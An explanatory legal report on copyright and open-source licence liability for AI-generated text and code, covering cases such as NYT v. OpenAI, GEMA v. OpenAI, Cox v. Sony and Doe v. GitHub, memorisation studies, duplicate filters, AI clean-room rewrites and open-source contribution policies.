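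These figures come from one party and cover only verbatim copies of articles in the lawsuit, not close paraphrase, pictures, or text from books and software. In March 2026, the judge overseeing discovery also ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against such copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In the larger set of 108 million conversations, the experts on both sides alleged only 68 reproductions, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. OpenAI's expert judged that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. Even a careful employee could miss copying like that in the other five.

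### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

A German court has found that ChatGPT's outputs infringed copyright in song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that simple requests made the chatbot return large parts of the lyrics word for word. On 11 November 2025 the court largely ruled for GEMA, rejecting only a claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

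The court found that the lyrics were copied twice, first when the model memorised them and again when it delivered them to a user (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The court accepted that this exception covers assembling the training data but held that it does not cover memorisation in the model.

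The court also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the copies, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed the models, and the users had entered only simple prompts (Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*). That reasoning may not protect a user who works hard to get around a model's refusal.

HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court, so the ruling is not final. The order forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics or store them on infrastructure in Germany. The law firm Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* warns that copyright owners can also seek injunctions and damages from companies that use AI. This is true when a company publishes the output. A German retailer that prints the lyrics on a birthday card makes and distributes its own copies, and OpenAI's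 responsibility for the first copy would not excuse the retailer.

### Who makes the copy, and why ignorance is no defence

US courts hold a person directly liable only for copying that the person's own act caused. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company let customers record programmes on its servers. The Second Circuit held that the customer who pressed the record button made the copy, not the company.

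Anthropic is making a similar argument in California. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) describes a March motion in which Universal, Concord and ABKCO asked the court to find that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs in both Claude's training and its outputs. Anthropic replied in April that training is fair use and that users, not Anthropic, cause any outputs containing lyrics (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026)).

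At a hearing in late October, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge*). No ruling had been reported by early December. In November, a federal judge in California dismissed the publishers' separate claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to try again (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

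This argument would hurt Anthropic's customers if it succeeded, because if the user makes the copy, the direct infringer is the employee and, through her, the company that deployed the model. The comparison with a video recorder is also imperfect, because a viewer chooses which programme to record, while an employee who asks for a cheerful birthday verse has not chosen to receive a protected one. The model supplies the words, which is close to the Munich court's reasoning. A US court could also find that both the provider and the user made the copy.

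This dispute matters most for output that never leaves the chat window. Once the insurer prints the handbook, posts it online or sends it to brokers, the insurer has itself copied or distributed the drawing, whoever made the first copy. The same applies to a company that ships code in a product. *Doe v. GitHub*, a lawsuit over code from an AI assistant, also involves open-source licences, which the next section covers.

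As with the engineer's code, the insurer's good faith is no defence in the United States. The rule is harsh on a company whose software gave no warning, but the illustrator did nothing wrong either, and the insurer chose to publish without checking. Good faith counts for more in some other countries. In Germany, a copyright owner can get an injunction against a blameless infringer, but can claim damages only if the infringer acted intentionally or negligently, and courts expect businesses to take considerable care.

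### What *Cox* changed

Good faith does matter for a company that only supplies a tool others use to infringe copyright. The leading case is now *Cox v. Sony*, in which the Supreme Court overturned the verdict against the internet provider Cox in March 2026. Music companies had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers sharing songs illegally. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), the companies argued that Cox kept repeat offenders for their fees while cutting off customers who did not pay.

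Many lower courts had held a supplier liable if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. In *Cox v. Sony*, the Supreme Court held that knowledge is not enough. A supplier is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", which means it induced infringement or tailored the service to it (quoted in Morrison Foerster, *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). All nine justices agreed on the outcome, but Justice Sotomayor would have kept the older test (AIPLA, *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, 2026).

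In December 2025, before the *Cox* decision, Stein allowed the publisher Ziff Davis to argue that OpenAI was liable for its users' infringement because it knew or should have known about it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025) predicted that *Cox* might overturn that standard. After *Cox*, the news publishers gave up their claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to users' infringement. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Stein dismissed those claims permanently and refused to let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* publishers add new ones against Microsoft.

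*Cox* should also protect most companies that offer a chatbot to the public. If a customer persuades the insurer's website assistant to recite a song, and a court treats the customer as the one who made the copy, the insurer is not liable merely because it knew this could happen. A company that advertises a tool for copying could still be liable. According to PPC Land, the publishers' brief lists customised versions of ChatGPT with names like "Bypass Paywall" and "Remove Paywall". Such names would make the products' purpose hard to deny.

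Under a separate rule, a company can still be liable for infringement that it profits from and could control, and *Cox* would not protect the insurer if its own handbook infringed.

This combination may shift risk from providers to their customers. If courts decide that users make the copies, providers will be liable for those copies only in the narrow circumstances that *Cox* allows, and the illustrator's remaining option will be to sue the company that published her drawing.

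### What a US claim can cost

A court can order an infringer to stop and order infringing copies destroyed. Complying may cost a company more than the damages if it has to recall a printed handbook or withdraw a product. The copyright owner can also claim her actual losses, usually the licence fee she would have charged, plus any profits the infringer made from the copying.

An owner may be able to choose statutory damages instead of proving its losses and the infringer's profits. The Copyright Act sets these at $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, up to $150,000 for wilful infringement, and as little as $200 if the infringer proves it had no reason to suspect infringement. Reckless disregard of the owner's rights counts as wilful, so a company that keeps distributing a drawing after a credible complaint risks the higher limit.

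A copyright owner can choose statutory damages only if she registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of first publishing it. Otherwise she can recover only her actual losses and the infringer's profits. A foreign owner can usually sue in the United States without registering, but needs timely registration to get statutory damages.

Suppose that twelve of the handbook's drawings each copy a different drawing by the same illustrator, who would have charged $500 for each licence.

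| Circumstances | For each drawing | For all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Timely registration, insurer proves innocence | From $200 | From $2,400 |
| Timely registration, ordinary infringement | $750 to $30,000 | $9,000 to $360,000 |
| Timely registration, wilful infringement | Up to $150,000 | Up to $1.8 million |
| Late registration | $500 plus profits from the copying | $6,000 plus profits from the copying |

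The number of handbooks does not affect the statutory amounts, which apply per work, not per copy. If the illustrator had published the twelve drawings as a single book, some courts would treat them as one work and award no more than $30,000 for ordinary infringement. If her published drawings carried a copyright notice and the insurer had access to them, the insurer could not claim innocent infringement to reduce the award. No court has decided whether access through a model's training counts as access under that rule.

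Late registration makes many small claims too expensive to pursue. Here, a lawyer would cost more than the $6,000 at stake. But late registration doesn't make the insurer's use lawful, and the illustrator can still ask the court to stop it.

AI companies fear these cases partly because damages depend on how courts count works. The *New York Times* is suing over 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024, according to PPC Land, and the publishers want a ruling that damages are counted per article rather than per newspaper issue. At the $750 minimum, damages for that many articles would be about $4.5 billion, assuming that the *Times* proved infringement of all of them and had registered them in time. The minimum for the roughly 35,000 daily issues from the same period would be about $27 million.

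### Do the training cases reach companies that only use a model?

Most of the large lawsuits concern the copies that AI companies made for training. In June 2025 a California judge held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The judge noted that the authors who sued had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies, and that the case would have been different if they had.

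Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another California judge ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. According to Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, the judge thought that training is usually not fair use, but that Meta won because the authors suing it had argued their case poorly. The authors suing Meta still have a claim about how it obtained their books. In July 2026 the judge refused to let them appeal early on part of that issue, according to Copyhype (2026). Ahmed and colleagues point out that the plaintiffs in both cases did not show substantial copying in the models' outputs, but the researchers' own results suggest that later plaintiffs may be able to.

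The first appeals ruling on AI training went against the AI company. Ross Intelligence used material derived from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a competing search tool. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that copyright protects Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law, and that Ross's use was not fair. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and relied on the fact that Ross used the material for a very similar purpose and aimed to compete directly with Westlaw.

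In England, Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image model Stable Diffusion. Getty abandoned its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed images. In November 2025 the High Court rejected the remaining copyright claim because the model did not store copies of Getty's photographs. The court found limited trade mark infringement because some older versions had produced pictures with Getty's watermarks. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point.

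None of these cases makes a customer liable for its provider's training. An employee who asks a model for a sales letter does not copy the books the provider trained it on. However, a company that fine-tunes a model on a competitor's protected material to build a rival product can face the same kind of infringement claim as Ross.

Companies that download a model face a further risk in Britain. UK law forbids a business to possess a copy that it knows, or has reason to believe, infringes copyright. If the appeal courts decide that a model's weights can be an infringing copy, a British company running the model on its own servers could be liable once it had reason to believe the weights infringed. A company that uses the model over the internet holds no weights and would avoid this risk, but its products could still be disrupted if a court ordered the provider to withdraw the model.

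The New York publishers' case may clarify when outputs infringe. In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. The publishers are pressing their output claims only against Microsoft for now, because they want Stein to rule first on their request to sanction OpenAI. Stein had not decided the motions as of 2 November, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

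A ruling that training is fair use would not settle whether a particular output is also fair use. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, made this distinction in a brief it asked to file in support of neither party. Rijo reports that the foundation considers OpenAI's training probably fair, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers, which it thinks is probably unfair. Training can serve a different purpose from the works it uses, which supports the fair use argument, but an output that repeats an article for someone who wants to read it serves the same purpose as the article.

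### The EU's duties on model providers

The EU's AI Act gives copyright duties to the providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting copyright owners' statements that they do not allow text and data mining of their work. The Act's introductory text says this should apply wherever the training took place. The provider must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

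These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before the duties began. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Copyright law, not the Act, makes an infringing output unlawful. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does cover outputs. It is a voluntary code that providers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its copyright chapter promise to take appropriate and proportionate technical measures to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, to forbid infringing uses in their terms, and to give copyright owners a contact point for complaints. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI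 signed only the chapter on safety and security.

These promises should reduce the number of infringing outputs, but they give a deploying company no defence if it publishes one. The ban on infringing uses may even make the company's position worse, since the provider can say that the company broke the contract. The training summaries are of limited use in checking an output because they describe datasets and the most heavily used websites, not individual works. If the illustrator complains, the summary might show that the provider collected data from a site that hosts her drawings, but not whether the model memorised any of them.

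Companies that only use a model do not have these duties. A company that modifies a model can become a provider, but under the Commission's guidelines this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. An insurer that fine-tunes a large model on its own claims letters will use far less than that.

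## Do open-source licences bind code that an AI reproduces or rewrites?

Some of the insurer's 2,000 lines may repeat code from a public software library. The library's author can sue for copying, as the illustrator could, but she has already given everyone permission to use her code on certain conditions. The insurer has never heard of the library, so it has probably broken those conditions.

### What the licences require

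The MIT licence, one of the most popular, lets anyone use, change and sell the code as long as every copy of it, or of a substantial part of it, includes the author's copyright notice and the text of the licence. The Apache licence is also permissive but adds a few duties, such as marking changed files.

The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the core of the Linux operating system. A company that distributes a program containing GPL code must share the source of the whole program, not just the copied part. The Lesser GPL (LGPL), a variant meant for libraries, lets a proprietary program use a library while the library itself stays open. The Affero GPL (AGPL), another variant, extends the duty to share source to companies that modify a program and let people use it over a network.

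| Licence of the copied code | If the insurer ships the module to brokers | If brokers only query the insurer's server |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Include the notice and licence text | No duty |
| GPL | Offer the whole module under the GPL, with source | No duty |
| LGPL | Offer the library's source and let brokers swap in a changed version | No duty |
| AGPL | Same as the GPL | Offer brokers the source of the modified program |

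A programmer who downloads the library can comply with the MIT licence in a minute, because the licence comes in the same folder. An AI assistant that reproduces forty lines from its training data usually omits the notice, so the insurer can breach even this easy licence without knowing it exists.

Code that matches an open-source project doesn't always need a licence. If copyright doesn't protect the forty matching lines, for example because they are the standard way to read a date, the author's licence conditions don't apply to them.

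### What a breach costs, and what it does not do

A company that breaks a licence's conditions is in roughly the same legal position as one with no licence. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a maker of model-railway software had copied files from a free project and removed the authors' names and notices. The trial court treated the licence terms requiring them as mere promises, which would have left the project with a contract claim worth very little because it gave its software away. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, held that the terms were conditions of the permission, so ignoring them could be copyright infringement and could justify an injunction.

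The owner may also be able to sue for breach of contract. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a California judge let such a claim proceed against a Korean maker of office software, partly because the company had stated publicly that it used Artifex's program under the GPL. That reasoning is hard to apply to AI output. An engineer who receives forty lines of code with no licence attached has hardly agreed to the GPL's terms, and version 2 of the GPL states that nobody has to accept it. But the same clause adds that nothing else gives permission to modify or distribute the code, so if the insurer argues that it never accepted the licence, it may escape the contract claim but gives up its only permission to copy.

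Damages can be substantial even for free software. In February 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay the software firm Entr'ouvert at least €650,000 for using its GPL library in a government project in breach of the licence. Entr'ouvert also sold the library on commercial terms, which gave the court a price on which to base damages.

A few copied GPL lines don't automatically turn the whole product into open-source software, though many managers believe they do. The insurer still owns its own expression in the module, and only the insurer can license it to others. A broker who finds the GPL lines gets a licence to those lines from their author, but no right to publish the rest. The usual copyright remedies don't include an order to publish the insurer's discounts.

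People still hold this belief because publishing the source is one way to cure a breach, and some companies have chosen it. In 2003, after programmers complained that a Linksys router contained GPL code, the company released the source, and hobbyists used it to build their own router software. The insurer could instead rewrite the lines, buy a commercial licence if the author sells one, or move the module to its own servers. Version 3 of the GPL also restores a first-time offender's rights if it fixes the breach within 30 days of being notified. Replacing the lines does not cancel liability for copies already shipped, although it usually makes a dispute much less serious.

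A legal theory now before the courts would make the popular belief more accurate. In 2021 the Software Freedom Conservancy sued the television maker Vizio in California, arguing that anyone who buys a device containing GPL software can enforce the licence as a contract made for the buyer's benefit and demand the source. Vizio moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in 2022, reasoning that a demand for source code is a different claim from copyright infringement. If that theory becomes settled law, brokers could demand source too. They would still have to show that the contract bound the insurer, which is difficult when a model supplied the code without its licence.

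### How often models reproduce existing code

In 2021, before its Copilot assistant went on general sale, GitHub published the first measurement of how often Copilot reproduces its training code. Its engineer Albert Ziegler examined 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot had made to GitHub's own employees. An automatic search for long overlaps with the training code flagged 473 of them. Ziegler discarded repeats, standard passages and text that the programmer had already typed, which left 41 cases of recitation, about one for every ten weeks that a person used the tool.

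Most of those 41 passages appeared in the training data more than a hundred times. The most extreme was the text of the GPL, which appeared in Copilot's training data more than 700,000 times and which Copilot suggested as the start of an empty file (Bersh 2026, *Beyond Infringement*, a student note in the *Stanford Law Review*).

The study is now dated. It covered one language and a small model that completed lines as people typed, and the company that ran it was selling the product. It also excluded code that many projects share, which is sensible for measuring memorisation but less useful for assessing legal risk, because common code can still have an owner. In July 2021 the programmer Armin Ronacher got Copilot to produce a famous routine from the game *Quake III*, including the original programmer's swearing in the comments. The game's code is under the GPL, but Copilot added a different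 licence.

In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao, He and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of whether models supply the right licence for code they reproduce. They asked 14 models to write functions that already existed in open-source projects, and counted an output only when it was so similar to the existing code that independent creation was implausible. Among the best models, 0.88% to 2.01% of outputs met this standard. Most models failed to give accurate licence information for such outputs, especially for copyleft code.

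At those rates, an engineer who generates 1,000 functions would get 9 to 20 that closely copy somebody else's. That is probably too high for the insurer, because the test asked for functions that could have been in the models' training data, and there is less existing code to copy for an unusual premium calculation. The estimate is more realistic for ordinary parts of a program, such as parsing a file or retrying a failed connection.

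Deliberate attempts to extract training code recover far more. Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, selected training samples that looked extractable and recovered 47% of them from a code model with 16 billion parameters. Larger models memorised more. Because the samples were preselected and the extraction was deliberate, the 47% is a poor guide to how often engineers would receive memorised code in ordinary work. But it does show what a plaintiff's expert might extract when trying to prove that a model contained the plaintiff's code.

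These researchers all tested models that write code when asked. A current coding agent also searches the web, opens other projects and installs packages, so it can copy a file that it never memorised. A lower memorisation rate in newer models would not reduce that kind of copying. It needs a different remedy, because the agent had access to the licence and the company can require it to record the source.

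Black Duck, which sells licence-scanning software, reported in 2025 that 56% of the 965 commercial codebases it audited in 2024 contained licence conflicts. Most of its audits are done when a company is being sold, and most conflicts come from whole components that programmers installed on purpose or that other components brought with them. The figure shows that licence breaches were common before AI wrote much code, but it doesn't measure how many of them AI caused.

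### How duplicate filters work

GitHub addresses this problem with a Copilot setting that blocks suggestions matching public code. According to its documentation, the software compares each suggestion and some surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with an index of public code on GitHub, and hides the suggestion if it finds a match or near match. A company can instead allow matches and have Copilot show links to the matching files and their licences, which is more useful to a programmer who is willing to comply with the licences. GitHub's own figure is that fewer than 1% of suggestions match.

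The filter checks suggestions against an index that GitHub fills from public repositories on its own site and refreshes every few months. It can therefore miss a library that its author published last week, deleted before the index was built, or hosts somewhere else. Because the filter compares text, it can also let through a copy that renames the variables and reorders two steps, even though the copy may still infringe.

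In October 2022 Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, posted an example of Copilot producing large parts of his LGPL-licensed sparse-matrix code without his name or the licence, even with the setting that blocks matches to public code switched on. A Copilot engineer replied that the output was similar but not identical. Both were probably right, but Davis's complaint was about copyright, and code doesn't have to be identical to infringe it.

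GitHub's 2025 documentation for its autonomous coding agent warned that the agent might generate matching code even where the customer had chosen to block it. A company that switched on the filter when Copilot only completed lines should check whether it covers the way its staff work now. A separate scanner avoids this gap because it examines the finished code, whoever or whatever wrote it, though its ability to detect paraphrased code is limited by the index it uses.

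### *Doe v. GitHub*

In November 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex. They had published code on GitHub under open-source licences, and complained that the tools reproduced it without their names, notices and licence terms. They relied on section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the same statute that provides for takedown notices. They did not make the obvious claim of copyright infringement, as the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out (EFF, 2025).

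Section 1202(b) protects copyright management information, which includes an author's name, a copyright notice and licence terms. It forbids intentionally removing or altering that information, or distributing copies knowing it was removed, if the person knows or should know that this will help infringement. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation.

Those sums partly explain the programmers' choice. If each unattributed snippet were a violation, the maker of a popular coding tool could owe billions. Bersh argues that courts have let section 1202 reach further than ordinary copyright, because a plaintiff need not show that the work deserves copyright and defendants generally can't plead fair use. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, however, held that fair use did defeat a section 1202 claim. Most volunteers have also never registered their code, which Americans must do before suing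 for infringement.

The case went before Judge Jon Tigar, who later decided *Trinidad*. He first held that the programmers could not seek money without showing that the tools had reproduced their own code, so they added examples involving code from three of the plaintiffs. Their amended complaint, described in the January 2024 order *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024), also alleged that Copilot's output was often a verbatim copy but "even more often it is a modification". This allegation undermined their claim under section 1202(b), because Tigar held that the section required an identical copy and dismissed the claim. Other trial judges had ruled differently, so the Ninth Circuit agreed to hear an early appeal.

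The programmers' opening brief, *Doe 1 Appellant Brief April 9 2025* (2025), argued that the identical-copy rule conflicts with the statute's text, context and purpose. STM, an association of academic publishers, the Authors Guild and other publishers' groups supported the programmers, warning that the rule would let an infringer escape the law by changing a few words.

On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the AI companies on a different ground in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026). In an opinion by Judge Eric Miller, the court first held that the programmers had standing, meaning enough of a stake to sue, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. It then considered the statute, which forbids removing or altering a copyright notice. By the programmers' own account, Copilot picks the statistically likeliest continuation of a prompt. The court concluded that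 Copilot therefore creates a new work that never had a notice, and removes nothing from an existing copy.

The court treated Copilot like someone who recites a poem from memory without naming the poet. That person may well infringe the copyright by reciting it on a stage, but she has not removed information from a copy, as she would have by photocopying the poem and cutting off the poet's name.

On that reasoning, the programmers could not have won merely by finding better matches, because they had already included examples in their complaint that they called "essentially verbatim". Imperfect copies are not automatically safe either. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), a comment by the technology trade group that had supported the defendants, notes that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed a notice.

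The reasoning fits least well when the model has memorised a passage. The training file presumably began with the author's name, and the output lacks it, so the name disappeared somewhere in between. If it disappeared when the companies prepared the files for training, that would look much more like removal from an existing copy. The programmers tried to argue this on appeal, in a brief with a heading that accuses the defendants of stripping notices from licensed code. But the court refused to consider the theory because they had not raised it properly in the trial court, writing that the "complaint is not about training." Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* also reports the refusal.

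Another lawsuit based on the training theory is further along. The news publishers Raw Story and AlterNet accuse OpenAI of removing authors' names and titles from their articles before training on them. A New York judge dismissed the case in November 2024 because the publishers had shown no concrete harm. The Second Circuit revived it on 4 December 2026 (Patton, 2026, *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*). The judges voted two to one and decided only that the publishers may sue, not that OpenAI broke the law (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*). If the publishers win, programmers could use the same argument.

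Anthropic cited the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub* ruling one day later in its dispute with the music publishers, who also accuse it of violating section 1202, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports…* (2026).

### What survives the ruling

Reactions to the decision did not divide neatly, because some of the strongest supporters of free software dislike strong copyright. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, welcomed it in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*. The group worried that the programmers' reading would have created a free-standing right to be credited, which could catch ordinary people who build on others' work as well as AI companies. CCIA went further, claiming in its headline that the court "saves AI Training". That is wrong, because the court never reached the training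 theory.

Open-source organisations mostly stressed that the court had decided little. *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026; the headline names the wrong court) quotes Duane O'Brien, who runs the Open Source Initiative, as saying that the judges answered a narrow question and did not decide whether anyone honoured the licences. Karen Sandler, executive director of the Software Freedom Conservancy, said that it was easy to read too much into the ruling and that it leaves open whether generating the code is itself infringement.

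They have the better reading. Two contract claims remain in the trial court, which has yet to decide O'Brien's point about the licences. The defendants' position on contract is also weaker than the insurer's would be, because GitHub hosts the repositories and their licence files and can't easily say it never saw the terms. A win for the programmers would therefore not make every Copilot customer liable for breach of contract.

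Under the ruling, the library's author probably can't claim $2,500 or more from the insurer merely because the assistant left out her notice, at least in the western states. She can still register her library and sue for infringement.

The insurer also shouldn't rely on the ruling where the assistant worked from a real file. Suppose the engineer's agent downloads the library, copies one file into the module and deletes the notice at the top to match the insurer's house style. That is clearly removal from an existing copy. The author would still have to prove that somebody removed the notice intentionally, and the insurer would argue that software has no intentions. That argument would be much harder to make if an engineer saw the deletion in the list of changes and approved it.

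### Clean rooms, and whether a model can be clean

A licence binds only those who use the author's expression, so a company that doesn't like the terms may write its own program to do the same job. The cautious way to do this is with a clean room. One team studies the original and writes down what it does, but not how the code expresses it. A second team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from that description. In the 1980s Phoenix Technologies used this method to reproduce the start-up software of IBM's personal computer, which let other manufacturers sell compatible machines.

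A clean room, in which people who have never seen a program write its replacement, is a way of proving that nobody copied. The managers in *Altai* relied on this precaution. US law doesn't require it, so a programmer who knows the original can also lawfully write a replacement. But if the two programs turn out alike, she can't use the easiest defence, which is that she never saw the original.

AI has made rewriting code quick enough for this distinction to matter widely. In early March 2026, Dan Blanchard released version 7.0.0 of chardet, a Python library that detects the likely character encoding of a text file. Mark Pilgrim had written the original in 2006 under the LGPL, and Blanchard had maintained it since 2012. Blanchard described the new version as a complete rewrite, made with Claude Code. He kept the library's name and the commands that other programs use to call it, but released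 it under the MIT licence.

Pilgrim objected on the project's GitHub page that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. He wrote that they had long exposure to the original code and that adding "a fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights.

Blanchard agreed that this was not a traditional clean room, since he had worked on the old code for more than a decade. But he argued that the only purpose of a clean room is to ensure that the new code isn't derived from the old, and that one can check this directly. He had started in an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code. He then compared the releases with JPlag, a program that universities use to catch copied assignments. No file in the new version was more than 1.29% similar to its counterpart in the previous release, whereas earlier releases had commonly scored above 80% against each other.

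On the facts the two men gave, Blanchard has the stronger legal argument, at least in the United States. The LGPL applies to the library and works based on it, and copyright law determines what counts as based on it. Pilgrim's point about exposure would prove access, which Blanchard admits, but not that the two programs share protected expression. The commands both versions share are the kind of text that *Google v. Oracle* treated as furthest from the core of copyright.

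The similarity score doesn't settle whether the rewrite copied the old version, because JPlag compares the structure of code and can miss a copied table of data or a distinctive overall design. Simon Willison examined the records that Blanchard published and found that Claude had consulted one file from the old version, a list of character sets and their properties. He leaned towards thinking the rewrite was legitimate but found both sides credible.

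Willison also raised the harder objection, that Claude had very likely trained on chardet. Zoë Kooyman, who heads the Free Software Foundation, told *The Register* that there is nothing clean about a model that has ingested the code it is asked to reimplement. That is correct as a description of the method. A human clean room depends on the second team not having seen the original code, and telling a model not to look at a popular library does not undo its training on that library.

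Splitting the work between two models doesn't help either if both trained on the same public code. Early in 2026, two critics of the practice launched Malus, a half-satirical service that offers to free companies from open-source licences. One set of AI agents describes a package, and another writes a replacement from the description. The joke is that this procedure follows the form of a clean room, even though both sets of agents may have memorised the original.

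A human programmer who read chardet ten years ago may write a new character-encoding detector without infringing, and there is no obvious reason to treat a model more harshly. But nobody can question a model about what it remembers, so its maker or user can only test it by trying to make it reproduce the original and by comparing the new code with the old. If neither test finds copying, the copyright owner can prove that the model had access to the original, but little more. These tests are most useful for famous libraries, which appear many times in training data. A model may be a more credible clean-room programmer for a rival's secret code than for open-source code, because the secret code was never in its training data.

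The insurer could use the same approach if it finds copyleft lines in the module. It should have somebody describe what those lines do, have the assistant write a replacement from that description in a new session without the old code, and keep the description, the prompts and a comparison of the results. Asking the assistant to "rewrite this so that it looks different" would undermine this approach, because the prompt would contain the original code and the log would show that the aim was to make it look different.

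The accepted way to change a project's licence is to ask everyone who wrote part of it, as the media player VLC did in 2011 and 2012, tracking down contributors one by one. A project that skips this by having an AI agent rewrite the code over a weekend escapes a promise made to its volunteers, whether or not the law allows it. Because a model wrote so much of the new chardet, Blanchard may also own too little of it for the MIT licence's conditions to bind anyone.

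### Rebuilding source code from a finished program

Proprietary software normally reaches customers as machine code, which computers can run but people can barely read. Decompiling it used to require rare skills and great patience, but language models have turned out to be good at it because the result is easy to check by compiling the reconstructed source and comparing the output with the original program. In December 2025, the programmer Chris Lewis described leaving Claude to decompile the Nintendo 64 game *Snowboard Kids 2* unattended, using this method.

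A matching decompilation must compile to the same machine code as the original, byte for byte, whereas a clean-room program aims to do the same job with different expression. Anyone who publishes a matching decompilation is therefore distributing something very close to a translation of the owner's program. In 2021, before AI could do this work, the games company Take-Two sued volunteers who had published reconstructed source code for two *Grand Theft Auto* games.

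Decompiling software to study it is sometimes lawful. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that Accolade, a games company, could copy and disassemble Sega's code to learn how to make compatible cartridges, because it had no other way to see the parts that copyright didn't protect. Accolade then wrote its own games. EU law lets customers decompile software for compatibility, and a 2021 Court of Justice ruling lets lawful buyers do so to correct errors too. Neither rule lets a company use a model to recreate a supplier's product so that it can stop paying for it.

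Software licences often forbid reverse engineering, and some US courts enforce that ban even where copyright law would permit it. An employee who gives a supplier's program to an AI agent and asks how it works may put the company in breach, even if none of the code is copied into a product. AI agents also make it easier for a broker to read the insurer's own module. Shipping only machine code used to protect the discounts reasonably well, but the insurer can no longer safely assume that it does. A company can lawfully use decompiling to recover a program whose source code it owns and has lost.

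### What open-source projects accept

Projects that receive AI-written code face a problem similar to the insurer's, and many have less money for lawyers. Most large projects rely on the Developer Certificate of Origin. By adding a "Signed-off-by" line, a contributor certifies that she wrote the change or otherwise has the right to submit it under the project's licence. A contributor who accepted forty lines from a model may not know whether she has that right.

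Several projects concluded that contributors could not honestly sign the certificate for AI-generated code. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned contributions made with AI tools in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. In May, the operating system NetBSD began presuming that code from a language model is tainted and requiring written approval from its core team before anyone adds it. QEMU, a program that imitates other computers, began declining AI-generated code in June 2025 because of doubts about the certificate.

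Other projects accept AI-generated code if a person takes responsibility for it. The Apache Software Foundation's guidance, first issued in 2023, allows such code if the tool's terms don't conflict with open-source licensing and any third-party material in the output is used with permission. It recommends naming the tool in the record of the change. Fedora, a Linux distribution, approved a similar policy in October 2025 that calls for disclosure and holds the contributor fully accountable. Under the Linux kernel's current documentation, AI agents must not add the sign-off line, since only a person can certify the origin of code, and should credit the tool in a separate "Assisted-by" line.

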